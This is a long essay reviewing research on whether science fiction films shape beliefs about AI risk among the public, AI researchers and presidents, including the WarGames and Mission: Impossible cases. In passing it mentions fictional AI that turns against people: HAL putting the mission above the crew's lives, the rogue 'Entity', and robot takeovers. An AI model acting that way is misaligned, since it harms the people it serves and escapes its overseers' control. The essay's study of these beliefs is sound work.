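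But *Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues accept that a story about dangerous technology might have produced more negative results. They also describe an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. None of these experiments assigned people to watch a whole film about a hostile AI and asked them weeks later how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Such an experiment would come closest to showing whether *The Terminator* makes people overestimate the risk.

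### Science fiction fans like AI more

In the survey that contained Bingaman's experiment, the people who watched the most science fiction were the most enthusiastic about AI. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020), 67 percent of frequent viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 percent of people who didn't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would benefit society. The opposite might be expected if films about murderous computers made people afraid of AI. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found the result "particularly fascinating" because the films are so often negative about AI.

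But people who are already keen on technology may watch more science fiction, which could explain the whole gap.

Suppose 79 percent of technology enthusiasts support AI development, compared with 49 percent of everyone else, and films have no effect on either group. If enthusiasts make up 60 percent of frequent viewers but only 20 percent of non-viewers, then 67 percent of frequent viewers and 55 percent of non-viewers will support AI development. These numbers are invented, but they match the survey result exactly, even though films change no one's mind in this example.

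Self-selection could even hide a loss of support caused by the films. If enthusiasm alone would have put frequent viewers 17 points ahead, and the films had then reduced their support by 5 points, the survey would still have found them 12 points ahead. The films could therefore frighten people despite the positive correlation. The correlation does count against the idea that the films frighten viewers enough to cancel out their initial enthusiasm.

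One way to deal with self-selection is to compare people who are alike in other respects. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) did this with the same survey in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Watching science fiction no longer had a significant relationship with support for AI once they controlled for sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, trust in scientific authority, reliance on technology, attention to technology news and other factors. Frequent viewers were also no more likely than others to mention AI's dangers when asked for the first thing that came to mind about it. People who named a film or a fictional AI in reply were about as supportive as everyone else.

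This makes self-selection the most likely explanation for the original gap, but this kind of adjustment can also remove part of fiction's real effect. A girl who loves *Star Trek* may start reading technology news because of it, and the news may then make her optimistic about AI. If researchers compare her only with people who read as much news as she does, they will miss that part of the programme's influence.

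### Following the same people

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Frequent viewers had become neither more nor less supportive of AI than other people who had started with the same views. People who followed technology news did become somewhat more supportive, with a difference of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale between those who followed it most and those who followed it least.

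Following people over time is better than a single survey because it separates changes in attitude from differences that existed at the start. But six months in 2020 is a short and late period for detecting the influence of films that had been famous for decades. Any lasting fear a man got from seeing *The Terminator* as a teenager would have been present at the first interview, and the analysis would have counted it as part of his starting point. So the result is evidence about how six more months of viewing affects adults, most of whom have probably already seen many films about robots.

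The average also obscured two opposite patterns. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' model predicts for the second interview, on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habits | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it almost every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it almost every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
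| Talks about it almost every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed technology news became more supportive of AI, while fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues became less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made the frightening films seem exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because menacing machines are more fun to talk about than helpful ones.

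These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't record what anyone talked about. The table also shows the model's extremes, and probably few people watch science fiction almost every day but almost never follow technology news. The researchers warn against overinterpreting the patterns, which together explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes. If the patterns hold up, they would help explain why researchers keep finding no average effect.

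### Support and worry together

Most of these studies measure attitudes on a single scale from opposition to support, which may be too simple. For *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

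A person can consistently hold both views, and regular viewers of science fiction have seen helpful machines as well as dangerous ones. Someone can also want more AI without wanting it to decide whom to shoot. This might explain why devoted fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's survey, while fans in the Delaware survey were more enthusiastic about AI in general. Science fiction may also have little to do with either opinion. Its fans may simply pay more attention to technology and so have more opinions about it, both favorable and unfavorable.

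Supporting a technology is also different from expecting it, and AI risk is partly a question about what will happen. In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 Americans about two technologies that nobody has built: mind uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make another planet habitable. They asked how much people supported each technology and how likely they thought it was that anyone would develop it.

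People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other differences. How often people watched didn't directly predict whether they expected either technology to arrive. But people who said science fiction immersed them mentally and emotionally thought both technologies were more likely, though the differences were modest.

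This fits the idea that absorbing stories make unfamiliar technologies seem more achievable, and the same process could lead people to expect AI to surpass them sooner. But the researchers measured absorption and expectations in the same survey and didn't assign anyone to watch anything. People who already expect humans to live on Mars may find a film about it more absorbing.

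## Where people say their ideas about AI come from

Researchers can also ask people what AI makes them think of, where they learned about it and whether films have influenced them. The answers suggest that films face more competition from other sources of ideas about AI than they did a few years ago. The answers are less reliable for showing whether a film has changed anyone's mind.

### Chatbots before robots

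In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 percent named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Only 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, similar to the shares for images and videos (7 percent) and generative AI and language models (6 percent). Another 16 percent gave answers outside Pew's categories, and 8 percent gave no answer. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the films people named included *The Terminator* and *2001*.

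Forty percent of the same people expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. Even if everyone who named robots or science fiction were a pessimist, about four in five pessimists would still have thought of something else first.

What people first think of depends on the question, though. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT when she hears "AI" may still think of Skynet when she hears "AI catastrophe", and Pew asked only about AI in general.

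Robots were more prominent in earlier surveys. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked British adults how they would describe AI to a friend, and 156 of the 622 who answered (25 percent) mentioned robots. In the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues at the University of Texas asked 1,222 Americans to describe AI in one word. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022) reports that 36.7 percent chose "robot", "android" or something similar. Another 11.0 percent gave answers classed as future technology, a category that included fictional machines such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and HAL.

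The Texas and Pew surveys asked questions too different to show that the share of Americans who associate AI with robots fell from 37 percent to 8 percent in six years. The Texas team asked people to sum up AI in one word, which makes "robot" an obvious choice. Pew asked for a type of AI, which encourages people to name a product they have used. The categories also differed, because Pew counted robots and science fiction together and the Texas team mostly counted them separately.

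Wording can also raise the figure, because it is much easier to agree with a suggestion than to come up with it unprompted. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023) reports on face-to-face interviews with 1,008 Poles in May 2023, months after ChatGPT came out. About 62 percent agreed that AI reminded them of robots.

Some of the American decline is probably real. Few people in 2020 had a chatbot worth naming as a source, while 49 percent of the adults in Pew's survey used one. To measure the decline, a pollster would have to ask a comparable sample one of the old questions.

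Even a person who says "robot" may be thinking of a factory or a robot vacuum rather than a film. In a Pew survey, 13 percent of American adults said they own a vacuum cleaner that uses AI. In the British survey, only 14 people mentioned fiction. Cave and colleagues suggest that people confuse AI with robots partly because films tend to give AI a body, and partly because the two research fields do overlap.

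### Films as a source of information

Many more people choose films as a source when researchers give them a list. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people online in July 2019 in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from movies or TV shows, compared with 45 percent from social media and 42 percent from television reports. Only 13 percent mentioned their own experience with AI products.

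In the Texas survey, 572 people (about 47 percent) said they got information about AI from the news, and 560 (about 46 percent) said they got it from entertainment media. They could choose more than one source, and many did. In Poland, 30 percent named science fiction films and series, and 56 percent named information in the media.

A few people openly reason from films. One American in the eight-country survey asked whether nobody watched movies or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". This is a clear case of generalising from fictional evidence. Most people who tick "movies" on a list probably mean something looser, such as that they first came across the idea in a film.

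In the eight-country survey, futuristic images of AI did not always go with more worry across countries. When asked how AI made them feel, 38 percent of South Koreans gave answers that Kelley and colleagues classed as futuristic, compared with 19 percent of Americans. This category included robots, aliens and Skynet, as well as plainer words such as "advanced". Yet only 14 percent of South Koreans gave worried answers, compared with 30 percent of Americans. Indians were the most enthusiastic, with 51 percent of those who had heard of AI saying it would be mostly good for society, compared with 21 percent in the United States.

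These differences could have many causes besides films. Kelley and colleagues report sources of information only for all eight countries combined, so nobody can tell from their figures whether Indians learn less from films than Americans do. They also caution that online panels in India, Nigeria and Brazil don't represent the general population, and that Indian panel members are especially inclined to give answers that make a good impression.

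Of the 300 Poles who named science fiction films and series as a source of their ideas about AI, 24 percent were negative about it, compared with 33 percent of the whole sample and about 37 percent of those who did not name them. If films made people afraid of AI, we would expect the opposite. Bieńko and colleagues think films may help people get used to a new technology. But better-educated Poles were more likely both to name films and to view AI favourably, so self-selection could explain the result. It could also explain the enthusiasm of science fiction fans in the University of Delaware survey.

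In Texas, people who named entertainment as a source of their ideas about AI were not significantly more or less likely to believe that AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to believe that AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news. Nader and colleagues conclude that, "assuming accurate self-reporting", which of the two people relied on made no difference to their beliefs.

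The data support a weaker conclusion, because people chose both their sources and their beliefs from lists on which they could tick as many boxes as they liked. Someone who ticks many boxes on one list will tend to tick many on the next, which could produce small correlations between every source and every belief.

### People who find screen AI realistic

Nader and colleagues found larger differences when they asked whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. Of the people who took a side, 455 said yes and 175 said no. According to the paper, those who said yes were "nearly 4 times more likely" to think they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI. They were also 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic about AI's future and 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI can take over the world.

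These figures are odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of probabilities. The odds of a belief are the number of people who hold it divided by the number who don't. Among people who found screen AI realistic, 153 thought they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI and 208 did not, so the odds were 0.74. Among people who found it unrealistic, 23 thought so and 126 did not, so the odds were 0.18. The odds ratio is 0.74 divided by 0.18, or about 4. But 42 percent of the first group held the belief, compared with 15 percent of the second, so the first group was only about 2.7 times as likely to hold it.

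The counts in the paper give these percentages for all five beliefs:

| Belief | Found screen AI realistic | Found it unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
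| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |

The first two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer. The odds ratios can be misleading, since the 83 percent figure for optimism is only 1.3 times the 64 percent figure.

The takeover belief is the most relevant to AI risk, but the evidence linking it to finding screen AI realistic is weak. Among people who found screen AI realistic, 108 of 455 (24%) held the belief, compared with 33 of 175 (19%) among those who didn't. The paper reports a *p*-value of .005, but a standard chi-square test on these numbers gives about .19, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

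The researchers' test may also have included people who neither agreed nor disagreed that screen AI is realistic. Across the whole survey, 228 people said that AI could take over the world, 87 of whom were outside the two groups. If everyone else gave the middle answer, that group had about 590 people, and roughly 15 percent of them said AI could take over. Adding them would make the result highly significant, but mainly because so few of them ticked the takeover box. They ticked it even less often than people who thought screen AI was unrealistic, which isn't what we would expect if trust in films were driving the belief.

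The paper's abstract also says that people who found screen AI realistic were more likely to see AI as an apocalyptic robot than to imagine it taking jobs. The counts show the reverse, with 54 percent of that group thinking AI could replace jobs and 24 percent thinking it could take over the world. The group was, however, less likely than the sceptics to mention jobs or surveillance. Nader and colleagues suggest that films concentrate on destructive robots and love stories, while the news covers economic worries and privacy. If they are right, people who trust films may be focusing on the wrong dangers.

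Even a strong link between people's beliefs about AI and how realistic they find fictional AI wouldn't show which came first. Someone who reads about AI systems escaping their operators' control may decide that *The Terminator* was more realistic than they had thought, in which case their belief about AI changed their opinion of the film. Judgments also varied by work, with about 57 percent of people calling the AI in *Black Mirror* realistic, compared with 35 percent for the *Terminator* films and 33 percent for *Star Wars*. Someone who calls screen AI "realistic" could therefore be thinking of a chatbot or an army of robots.

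### Sixty students in Budapest

Long interviews can show how people use films when they talk about AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 students at universities in Budapest. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Half were interviewed in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024 and 2025.

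Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without prompting. The interviewers also asked whether it had influenced them, and only eight said no. Seven of those eight had already mentioned it unprompted.

The eight students who denied any influence mentioned science fiction about as often as the others did (88 percent compared with 83 percent), so a student's denial is a poor guide to how much she used films in conversation. This doesn't demonstrate that people are unaware of what influences them. The denials could still be true, because a student can use a film to illustrate a belief she holds for other reasons. About a third of the students used titles as shorthand. One, asked to imagine a bad future, answered "Like the Matrix!"

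Some students had learned the plots of science fiction secondhand, so comparing viewers with non-viewers can miss a film's influence. One woman who never watched science fiction knew about robot takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Another student said he was influenced by *The Terminator* even though he hadn't seen it.

### The imagination gap

The interviewers asked the students to imagine one very bad future with AI and robots and one very good one, regardless of how likely each was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen.

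The students imagined bad futures easily. One described a world in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and a robot dictatorship that left people living in smaller communities. He thought this probably came from a film but couldn't remember the title. Descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare, better schools and robots that did the dishes. Only a few students connected the good futures with science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". More than half of the students noticed it and said that the bad future was easier to describe.

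Vicsek and Pinter think the gap exists because science fiction contains many detailed disasters and hardly any detailed utopias. This is plausible, but bad futures may also be easier to describe for reasons unrelated to films. A war has sides, events and an outcome, while a good future may consist largely of things not going wrong. One student said that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for a story, which would explain both why screenwriters avoid such worlds and why students struggle to describe them. Researchers could test Vicsek and Pinter's explanation by giving some people a detailed story about a good future with AI and seeing whether they then invent richer ones than people who weren't given the story.

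Despite the gap, most of the students thought extreme film scenarios improbable and found the mildly helpful robots more achievable. The availability heuristic would instead predict that the futures they could picture most vividly would also seem the most likely. A vivid image therefore doesn't determine what someone believes, though the films may still have made disaster seem more likely to the students than it otherwise would have.

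### A hundred years away

Students usually thought that films greatly exaggerate real problems. Only six dismissed science fiction as entirely unrealistic, and only two considered it highly realistic. Many thought something like a film's scenario might happen eventually, but typically in 100 to 200 years.

Placing an AI takeover in the distant future conveniently lets a person accept that the danger is possible without having to do anything about it. If the danger is closer, this is a harmful mistake. The students might have put a takeover in the distant future because films made it look like science fiction, which would be a form of absurdity bias, or they might have had a reasonable view of how fast technology develops. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots, but their interviews weren't designed to measure this. The interviewers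 also asked for visions of the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged everyone to think about the distant future.

A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so negative that they became more favourable towards AI. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect.

The students also talked much more about uprisings and the collapse of civilisation than about problems AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, lost jobs and misinformation. This was especially true before ChatGPT was released. It is the clearest sign in the interviews that fiction can direct attention to the wrong scenario, but it isn't proof, because asking people to imagine a very bad future encourages them to describe a catastrophe.

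### After ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system, and several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI. Films were therefore often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and whether automated decisions were fair. Students in the first round often assumed that AI wouldn't be able to make real art for the foreseeable future, but hardly anyone still thought so in the second.

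Students drew different conclusions from using AI. Some thought that if ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might have been partly right. Others felt that using it had shown them how much the films exaggerated.

The two rounds involved different students, 30 each time, and the news about AI had changed between rounds as much as the products had. So the interviews can't establish that using ChatGPT caused the shift. But that explanation is plausible, and Pew's figures for 2026 are consistent with it. The participants in Yang's study of imagined pandemics also stopped relying on fiction once they had lived through a pandemic.

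Personal experience isn't always a better guide than a film. Someone who has watched a chatbot make silly mistakes has evidence about that chatbot, but she may underestimate what later systems could do. The good futures the students imagined had a similar weakness, since most were slightly improved versions of the present, with a smarter home and a robot that cooked.

### What people can't report

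One of the Budapest students said that she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* when the interview began. On reflection, she didn't think the future would look like that, but the image still came to mind first. Her account is probably reliable on both points, because people can generally say what they are picturing and whether they believe it.

To say whether films influenced their views on AI, people have to compare those views with the ones they would hold if the films had never been made. They can't observe those alternative views, so they can only guess, perhaps from a general idea of how films affect people. One student who had never seen *The Terminator* but said it had influenced him may well have been doing this. He could be right, but an interview about robots and science fiction also encourages that answer.

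People may also misremember where their ideas came from. The experiments with planted facts showed that people can mistake something they learned from a story for something they already knew. Someone who got her idea of AI from a childhood film might also correctly name the news as a source, because a reporter repeated the idea last week beside a picture of a Terminator.

Self-reports would be more useful combined with an experiment. Researchers could ask a random half of their participants where their picture of an AI catastrophe came from before asking how likely one is, and ask the other half only for the estimate. If tracing the picture to a film changed people's estimates, that would suggest they hadn't been taking its origin into account. Young and Carpenter came close to this. They asked some people which films they had seen and then asked about autonomous weapons, but they didn't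 ask them where their own ideas came from.

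## Whether experts and policymakers are affected too

People who build AI or write laws about it grew up with the same films as everyone else. They may be better at resisting the films' influence, since researchers know how the systems work and officials can ask advisers. But a mistaken belief can do far more damage when the person who holds it runs a laboratory or signs executive orders. There is less evidence about these two groups than about the public, and it consists mostly of interviews and anecdotes, because laboratory directors and presidents rarely take part in experiments.

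### What AI researchers read

In a pilot study published as *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a literature professor at Cambridge, and her colleague Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They concluded that literature plays a role in what people research, why they chose the field, and how they form a community, explain their work, think about ethics and imagine future societies.

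Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, gives examples of fiction's influence. A researcher in network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it hadn't given them their ideas. Isaac Asimov's robot stories made another interviewee want to become an expert in cognitive robotics. One major research centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she ought to read them.

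Few of these influences are beliefs about risk, and some, such as inspiration for a cooler interface, don't distort anything. But the influence on career choice could matter more than it seems to. If stories about lovable robots draw people into AI research, the field may end up more hopeful than it would otherwise be, even if no researcher reasons badly from a story. Shared reading could also give colleagues the same blind spots. Dillon's own concern is that shared reading may exclude people, since the favourite books seem to be mainly by white Anglo-American men.

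The role of fiction closest to AI risk is helping researchers imagine future societies. The researchers mentioned Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Banks's Culture novels. In the Culture novels, benevolent machines far cleverer than people run a civilisation without scarcity. A researcher could use the Culture to ask what people would do all day if machines did the work, which is a reasonable thought experiment. She could also come to feel that very intelligent machines tend to be kind, which would be generalising from fictional evidence. The published examples don't show which the researchers were doing.

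Twenty interviews can't show how common these influences are, and the researchers, like the Budapest students, could only guess what they would have believed without the stories. Dillon herself warns that claims of direct influence are rarely true. One of her examples is the communications satellite, which a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay counted among fiction's successful predictions. Arthur C. Clarke proposed it in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. But Clarke's fiction did inspire Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to spend six months trying and failing to design a space elevator.

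### What experts think fiction does to other people

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars online in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). Some worked in AI and computing, and others in AI ethics, literature, education and the social sciences. When asked which stories about AI were most common, they mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. They all thought public discussion swung unhelpfully between threats and miracle cures, and they mostly blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies.

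Chubb and colleagues conclude that these stories "distract and mislead" the public. Their interviews show only that 25 scholars think so, and they acknowledge in the paper that they studied this group's beliefs about the stories. Their main questions did not cover whether films had affected the scholars' own views. People tend to think the media influence others more than themselves, a pattern communication researchers call the third-person effect. The scholars may have been right about the public, but surveys and experiments are a much better way to find out.

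The availability argument applies to serious books as well as films. A humanities scholar directed it at the reading habits of experts, saying that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about superintelligence, which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Almost all the scholars also said that superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality, although they disagreed about how likely it was. One called even human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction" than something anyone could realistically expect. Another said that existing systems could do only narrowly defined tasks and that the idea of them substituting for humans was "absolute nonsense". That was a fair description of most systems in 2020 but is badly wrong about those of 2026.

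The interviews can't show whether this was absurdity bias or an ordinary misjudgment of how fast the technology would develop. The same uncertainty applies to the Budapest students who put an AI takeover a century or more away. But the interviews do suggest that experts who worry about films frightening the public should also ask whether the same films have made them too relaxed about AI risk.

Expertise can also improve what someone takes from a film. One scientist described HAL's behaviour in *2001* as "an error of specification", because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. This is close to researchers' idea of a system that pursues the wrong goal without malice. But the scientist already knew about specification errors, and a viewer who didn't might just remember a sinister computer.

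### Two laboratory leaders

Leaders of AI companies mention fiction in public. On 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her". In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with the voice of his operating system. The post shows that Altman saw a resemblance and expected his followers to see it, but not whether the film shaped the product or whether he considered the romance's unhappy ending.

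In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that people who discuss radical AI futures often adopt an excessively "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, and that others then take them less seriously because the ideas seem absurd. He did not say that novels had misled him or his colleagues.

Near the end of the same essay, Amodei discusses Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a visitor from the Culture defeats the emperor of a brutal society at the game that society uses to choose its rulers. Amodei uses this to illustrate his view that values such as fairness and cooperation tend to win, even in a contest designed around ruthlessness. The novel isn't evidence for that view, though Amodei also gives reasons that don't depend on it. His choice of a science fiction novel to illustrate one of his most hopeful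 claims is still striking, given how aware he is of the drawbacks of sounding like science fiction.

Public statements of this kind are weak evidence of what leaders believe, because chief executives choose references that will please an audience and journalists repeat the memorable ones.

### Whether knowledge protects

In 2013, Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested whether people who know a subject catch a story's mistakes about it. They added a step to the usual experiment on story errors by asking people general knowledge questions two weeks before giving them stories that contained errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. This let them see what happened to facts that each person had already shown they knew.

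People repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had answered correctly, with the highest confidence, two weeks earlier. The stories misled them about as much on facts they had known as on facts they hadn't. To catch an error, readers apparently have to recall the right answer at the right moment, and people following a plot often don't.

In 2017, Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh tested biology and history graduate students, whose knowledge of their fields goes well beyond common facts such as Edison inventing the light bulb. They asked the students questions with false assumptions built in, such as which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in. (They were searching for gold.) The students missed fewer of these errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later, but they still missed some, even when the researchers put the errors in bold and underlined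 them.

Expertise therefore seems to give partial protection against false facts. An AI researcher watching a film in which a computer becomes dangerous as soon as it becomes conscious will probably notice that real systems don't develop that way. She might miss a smaller error in a thriller she is enjoying. When she writes a risk assessment at work, she has time to recall what she knows and colleagues to correct her, so the laboratory results probably overstate the risk of such errors affecting her work.

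Expert knowledge helps less with forecasts. An expert on how today's models learn knows no fact that contradicts a film about 2050, and the experiments all used errors that known facts could contradict. Her training gives her better grounds for an estimate, but she still can't know the answer.

### How experts and the public differ

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares survey answers from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, collected in the second half of 2024. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences covering subjects from technical research to business and ethics.

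| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about AI reducing human connection | 37% | 57% |
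| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts seem to have different worries from everyone else, as well as fewer of them. They worried about inaccurate information and bias about as much as other people did, and they were nearly twice as likely to expect truck drivers to lose work. The first three rows of the table could support the view that films frighten the uninformed, but the other rows fit it less well.

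The gap in optimism could have several causes. Experts know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and people who expect a technology to do harm are less likely to make a career of it. Many experts also earn their living from AI. In the survey, 76 percent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public, and both groups may have been right about their own prospects.

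The experts were also mostly men, who tend to be more positive about AI than women. Among experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country. Judging from those figures, roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, and the percentages for each sex had stayed the same, about 50 percent of the experts would have been positive. The sex ratio therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

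Films may have made the public too fearful, or hopeful novels may have drawn optimists into the field. Either would produce the same difference in the survey, and McClain and colleagues didn't ask what anyone watched or read. The experts' answers aren't a reliable standard for judging the public's, because the 21 conferences covered a wide range of subjects, and someone who builds medical imaging software has no special knowledge of how likely a catastrophe is. Pew also left the expert sample unweighted because it had no reliable figures on AI experts as a whole, so the results describe only those who replied.

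Even experts' opinions vary with where they work. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent at private companies. Experts may have formed these opinions at work, or chosen their jobs partly because of them.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The best-documented case of a film affecting technology policy is *WarGames* (1983). In the film, a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war because he thinks he is playing a game. Kaplan (2016) used interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct how the film affected policy, in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*.

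President Reagan watched the film WarGames at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms talks, he put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, after a series of memos and studies, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications, known as NSDD-145.

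Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, confirms part of this in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. He remembers Nancy Reagan breaking the silence afterwards to ask whether what they had seen could really happen. But Weinberg thought the film was about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that it had reinforced Reagan's existing wish to get rid of them. He denies that films changed the president's nuclear or Soviet policy, and says Reagan watched them mainly for entertainment. His denial doesn't cover computer security, where the claim of influence is strongest.

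Officials already had reasons to act when the film came out. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that people could break into networked computers. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer, knew that the National Security Agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and inferred that other countries could do the same to the United States.

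The government also already had a policy to revise. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is a declassified draft of what became NSDD-145. According to its cover note, dated 7 September, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. The note describes the addition of computers as a significant change in the policy's scope and the National Security Agency's larger role as controversial.

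Neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames*, but this is weak evidence against its influence, since officials seldom cite films in directives. The timing fits Kaplan's account, in which the president's question prompted the work, but it also fits a routine update of a six-year-old policy. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a technical reason for combining telecommunications and computing: new technology was erasing the distinction between them. The film probably brought the problem to the president sooner than it would otherwise have reached him, but it is much less likely to have determined what the directive said.

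Even if Kaplan is right about the film's influence, it didn't distort Reagan's judgment. He asked someone who could check the idea and learned that the danger was real. The film was also unusually well informed, because its two screenwriters had asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The government had largely ignored Ware for 16 years before his knowledge reached the president through the film.

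According to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, congressional committees considering laws against hacking watched clips from *WarGames*, and some participants described it as realistic. Congress had already been studying computer crime for about a decade, and a subcommittee had held a hearing on one bill in September 1982, as the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records. Publicity about hackers added to the pressure for a law, which Congress passed in 1984. But dishonest employees with authorised access were a far greater source of computer crime than outsiders. If the film made legislators think mainly of clever teenagers, it drew their attention away from the larger problem. The news would have contributed too, because in the summer of the film's release the FBI was investigating a group of young hackers from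 Milwaukee who had broken into computers across the country.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The equivalent story about AI appears in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which reported that President Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

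Reed is a reliable source on the screening, but he didn't say that the film led to the order, and even when joking he acknowledged that Biden was already concerned. The timing makes it unlikely that the film had a large influence. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July, the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that the government was already developing an executive order. The government's standards agency had published a framework for managing AI risks in January, and the White House had announced further measures in May, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Biden had also met campaigners in San Francisco in June to discuss AI.

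The order's contents also suggest other influences. Boak and O'Brien trace its provisions on labelling AI-generated content to fake images and voices that Biden had seen and heard, including fake pictures of himself and his dog. He was especially worried that fraudsters would imitate the voices of older people's relatives. These demonstrations are a better explanation for the provisions than the film, although the Entity also imitates a voice in it, because Reed said they impressed and alarmed the president. The film may have made Biden more determined, but nobody has shown that it changed the text of the order.

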